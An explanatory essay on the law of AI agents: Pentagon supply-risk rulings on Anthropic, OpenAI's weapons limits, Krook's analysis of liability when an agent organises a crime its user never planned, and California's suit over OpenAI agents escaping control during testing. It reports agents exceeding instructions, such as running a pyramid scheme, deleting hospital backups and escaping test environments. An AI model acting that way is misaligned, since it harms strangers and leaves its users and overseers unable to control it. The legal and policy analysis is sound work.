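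Two courts have reached opposite results under different procurement laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that one of the Pentagon's supply risk designations of Anthropic was illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish a critic. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found no evidence of a backdoor through which Anthropic could reach models in national security systems. She also noted that Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology days before he declared the company a risk.

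On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic already builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use them to block authorised work. The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that only its actions mattered (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Unless the court reverses the ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of defence work.

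Neither court decided whether autonomous weapons are lawful or whether Claude is fit to control one. The immediate lesson for other suppliers is that a company insisting on such a limit may lose more business than the contract it is negotiating.

### Why "cloud-only" may not be enough

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract hours after Hegseth turned against Anthropic. Its published terms forbid using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". OpenAI says it will enforce this partly by running its models only in the cloud, never on devices such as drones. The argument is that an autonomous weapon needs its software on board because an enemy can cut its connection.

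The restriction stops OpenAI's model from steering a drone that has lost contact, but a model in a data centre can make most of the important decisions earlier. Suppose it studies images at nine o'clock, ranks 40 vehicles as targets and assigns one to each of 40 drones. The drones download their assignments and take off. At ten, jamming cuts every link, and a small program on each drone finds the assigned vehicle and attacks it. OpenAI's model chose every target without running on a drone, and if no person reviewed the list, the whole system was autonomous.

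Relays also blur the distinction, because they can keep drones connected to data centres. Transformer cites reporting in The Atlantic that Anthropic rejects the distinction for this reason. A cloud model could also help write a drone's software months before a battle, as Claude did for the Russian freelancers' swarm.

OpenAI's second safeguard requires a person to make certain high-stakes decisions, but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires a person to approve a strike, the clause doesn't either, and the Pentagon can change its own policy. OpenAI also plans to use classifiers to help enforce these terms. A source familiar with the negotiations told The Verge that the classifiers couldn't confirm whether a person had reviewed a strike, and that OpenAI couldn't use them to block anything the government considered legal.

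OpenAI's full contract isn't public, so it may contain stronger terms. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, has named human responsibility for the use of force as one of its main principles. He reportedly told staff that OpenAI doesn't get to make operational decisions. Both companies accept that soldiers should run the war, but they differ over whether a supplier should insist on a limit that the law doesn't impose.

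### When the agent commits the crime

Military rules at least assume a chain of command. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, asks who is guilty when an ordinary user's agent organizes a crime the user didn't plan. In his example, the user tells it to "make me lots of money". The agent designs an illegal pyramid scheme, in which members earn money by recruiting others, and hires people online to register a company and run its meetings. The user is shocked to find out. Krook concludes, mostly from UK law, that possibly nobody is guilty. The agent can't be guilty, because the law treats it as property.

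To show intent, a prosecutor would have to prove that the user wanted the scheme or knew it was virtually certain to result. A request to make money doesn't prove that. Recklessness requires that the user knew of a risk and unreasonably took it. A user who had read the agent's plan, or had seen the agent break the law before, might be reckless. A user who wrote "don't tell me how" might be too, because deliberate ignorance can be evidence of what a person suspected. Negligence requires only that a reasonable person would have foreseen the risk, but it isn't enough for most serious crimes of dishonesty.

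A user who discovers the scheme may have committed no crime if they shut it down and return the money, but if they leave it running for another week, they can hardly claim that they didn't intend what the agent is doing. Krook concentrates on the original instruction, but in many real cases what the user does after discovering the scheme would be easier to prosecute.

The developer is even less likely to have intended the harm. To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the developer owed them a duty of care and that its breach caused foreseeable harm. Test results in which the model had already invented frauds would help the victim. The developer could answer that it followed accepted industry practice, which is a defence for professionals if the practice makes sense. It could also argue that a user broke the chain of causation by disabling its safeguards. Victims of a pyramid scheme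 have an extra problem, because English courts seldom award damages for negligence that causes only financial loss.

Some scholars call it negligent to run a risk when the probability of harm multiplied by its size exceeds the cost of preventing it. Suppose a £1 million safeguard would prevent a one-in-a-thousand chance of a £5 billion loss. The expected loss is £5 million, so leaving the safeguard out is negligent. If the developer puts the chance at one in ten thousand, the expected loss falls to £500,000 and the omission looks reasonable. Nobody knows these probabilities well, and the developer usually has the best data.

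The people the AI agent hires are guilty only if they know the essential facts. Krook cites an old case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, not knowing it was poisoned, gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife, whom lawyers call an innocent agent. Someone who only registers a company for the pyramid scheme is probably innocent too. Someone who runs its weekly meetings and hears members told to recruit their friends would find it harder to claim innocence.

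A user who planned a crime is clearly liable for it. Liability is harder to settle when the agent does more than the user planned, as when a thief's agents copy a hospital's files and also delete its backups. Krook suggests that the thief is liable for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. He relies on the rule in *Chan Wing-siu*, which the UK Supreme Court rejected in *R v Jogee* in 2016. Foresight is now only evidence of intent. The thief may still be guilty of a separate offence, because British computer-crime law also covers reckless damage.

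Krook sorts his scenarios into 20 outcomes and finds no liability in nine. This overstates the gap, because five of the nine are for the agent itself, and imprisoning an agent would serve no purpose. Among people and companies, the count is four of 15. Because each outcome is for a single party, a user may also escape liability in a scenario where a hired helper doesn't.

Krook proposes strict liability, which means liability without proof of fault, for users and hired workers when a danger is common knowledge. He compares an agent to a dangerous animal whose keeper must pay for the damage if it escapes. Strict liability would compensate victims without a long argument about what the user foresaw, and it would give users a reason to supervise their agents. It seems too harsh for the hired workers, who may see only one small task and have no way to inspect the agent. Krook would also make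 it a crime to knowingly bypass a model's safeguards, though he admits that this could apply to honest researchers.

### California against OpenAI

Foreseeability is also central to the case California filed against OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face intrusion. Attorney General Rob Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he blames a culture that puts growth above safety.

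This is a civil case, so California doesn't have to prove that anyone intended a crime. The state claims that OpenAI misled the public and broke California's law on unfair business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. Bonta cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the company reported these itself, and they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

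OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If every lab knew that agents behave this way, OpenAI may not have been unusually careless, but it would have trouble claiming that the danger surprised it.

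California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, but the more serious threat is that California is also asking it to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender profits. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

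OpenAI both built and ran the agents, which makes the case simpler than most. A ruling against OpenAI wouldn't settle who pays when a customer runs a company's agent and the agent attacks a stranger.

### Interaction and verification

The rules deal best with harm a user intended. They are weaker on harm nobody ordered, and weaker still when two sides' agents provoke each other.

| Rule | Harm the user intended | Harm nobody ordered | Two sides' agents interacting | Can outsiders check compliance? |
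|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Forbids attacks on civilians | Requires precautions, but a mistake may not be a crime | Judges each attack separately | Sometimes, from damage and records |
| Directive 3000.09 | Relies on the law of war | Requires human judgment, but excludes cyber capabilities | No limit on mutual escalation | Very little |
| Trump–Xi understanding | Leaves people free to order attacks | Could prevent some, if people really decide | Might slow major escalation | No published method |
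| Suppliers' limits | Can forbid some uses | Can reduce errors | Cover only that supplier's models | The supplier may see some use, but the public sees little |
| Criminal law | Clearly covers the user | Depends on what people knew | Cause is hard to trace | Police can seize devices and logs |
| California's civil claims | Not aimed at users | Aimed directly at this | Could reach a careless developer | A court can order disclosure |

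The law of war is poorly suited to limiting escalation. Its proportionality rule compares the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage of an attack, but leaves out the risk that the enemy's agents will respond with a larger one. Fifty strikes between two sets of agents could each be lawful even if the whole exchange was a disaster for both countries. The UN Charter's rules on self-defence do limit retaliation, but governments normally apply them to decisions by leaders, who may learn of an exchange between agents only after it has ended.

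Any agreement to keep people in charge also needs a way to catch cheating. In the first version of the delegation game, each side gained one point by delegating, whatever its rival did. If a side that delegates is caught with probability *q* and then loses *F* points, delegating leaves it worse off on average once *qF* is greater than 1. A penalty just above 2 points is enough if the chance of detection is 50%, but at 2% the penalty must exceed 50. The chance of detection would probably be low, since a change to an agent's permissions leaves almost nothing for an outsider to see, and few countries could impose a huge penalty on a nuclear power.

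Better records could raise that chance. Each army could log who approved every attack and, the same day, give a neutral body a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, which wouldn't reveal its contents. After a disputed strike, the army could open the log, and the fingerprint would show whether anyone had altered it since. This wouldn't prove that the officer had thought about the decision or that the army had logged every attack, and the army could refuse to open the log.

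Criminals would never join such a scheme. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine can delete the instructions they gave an agent, and a prosecutor may then be unable to prove whether the agent exceeded those instructions or followed them.
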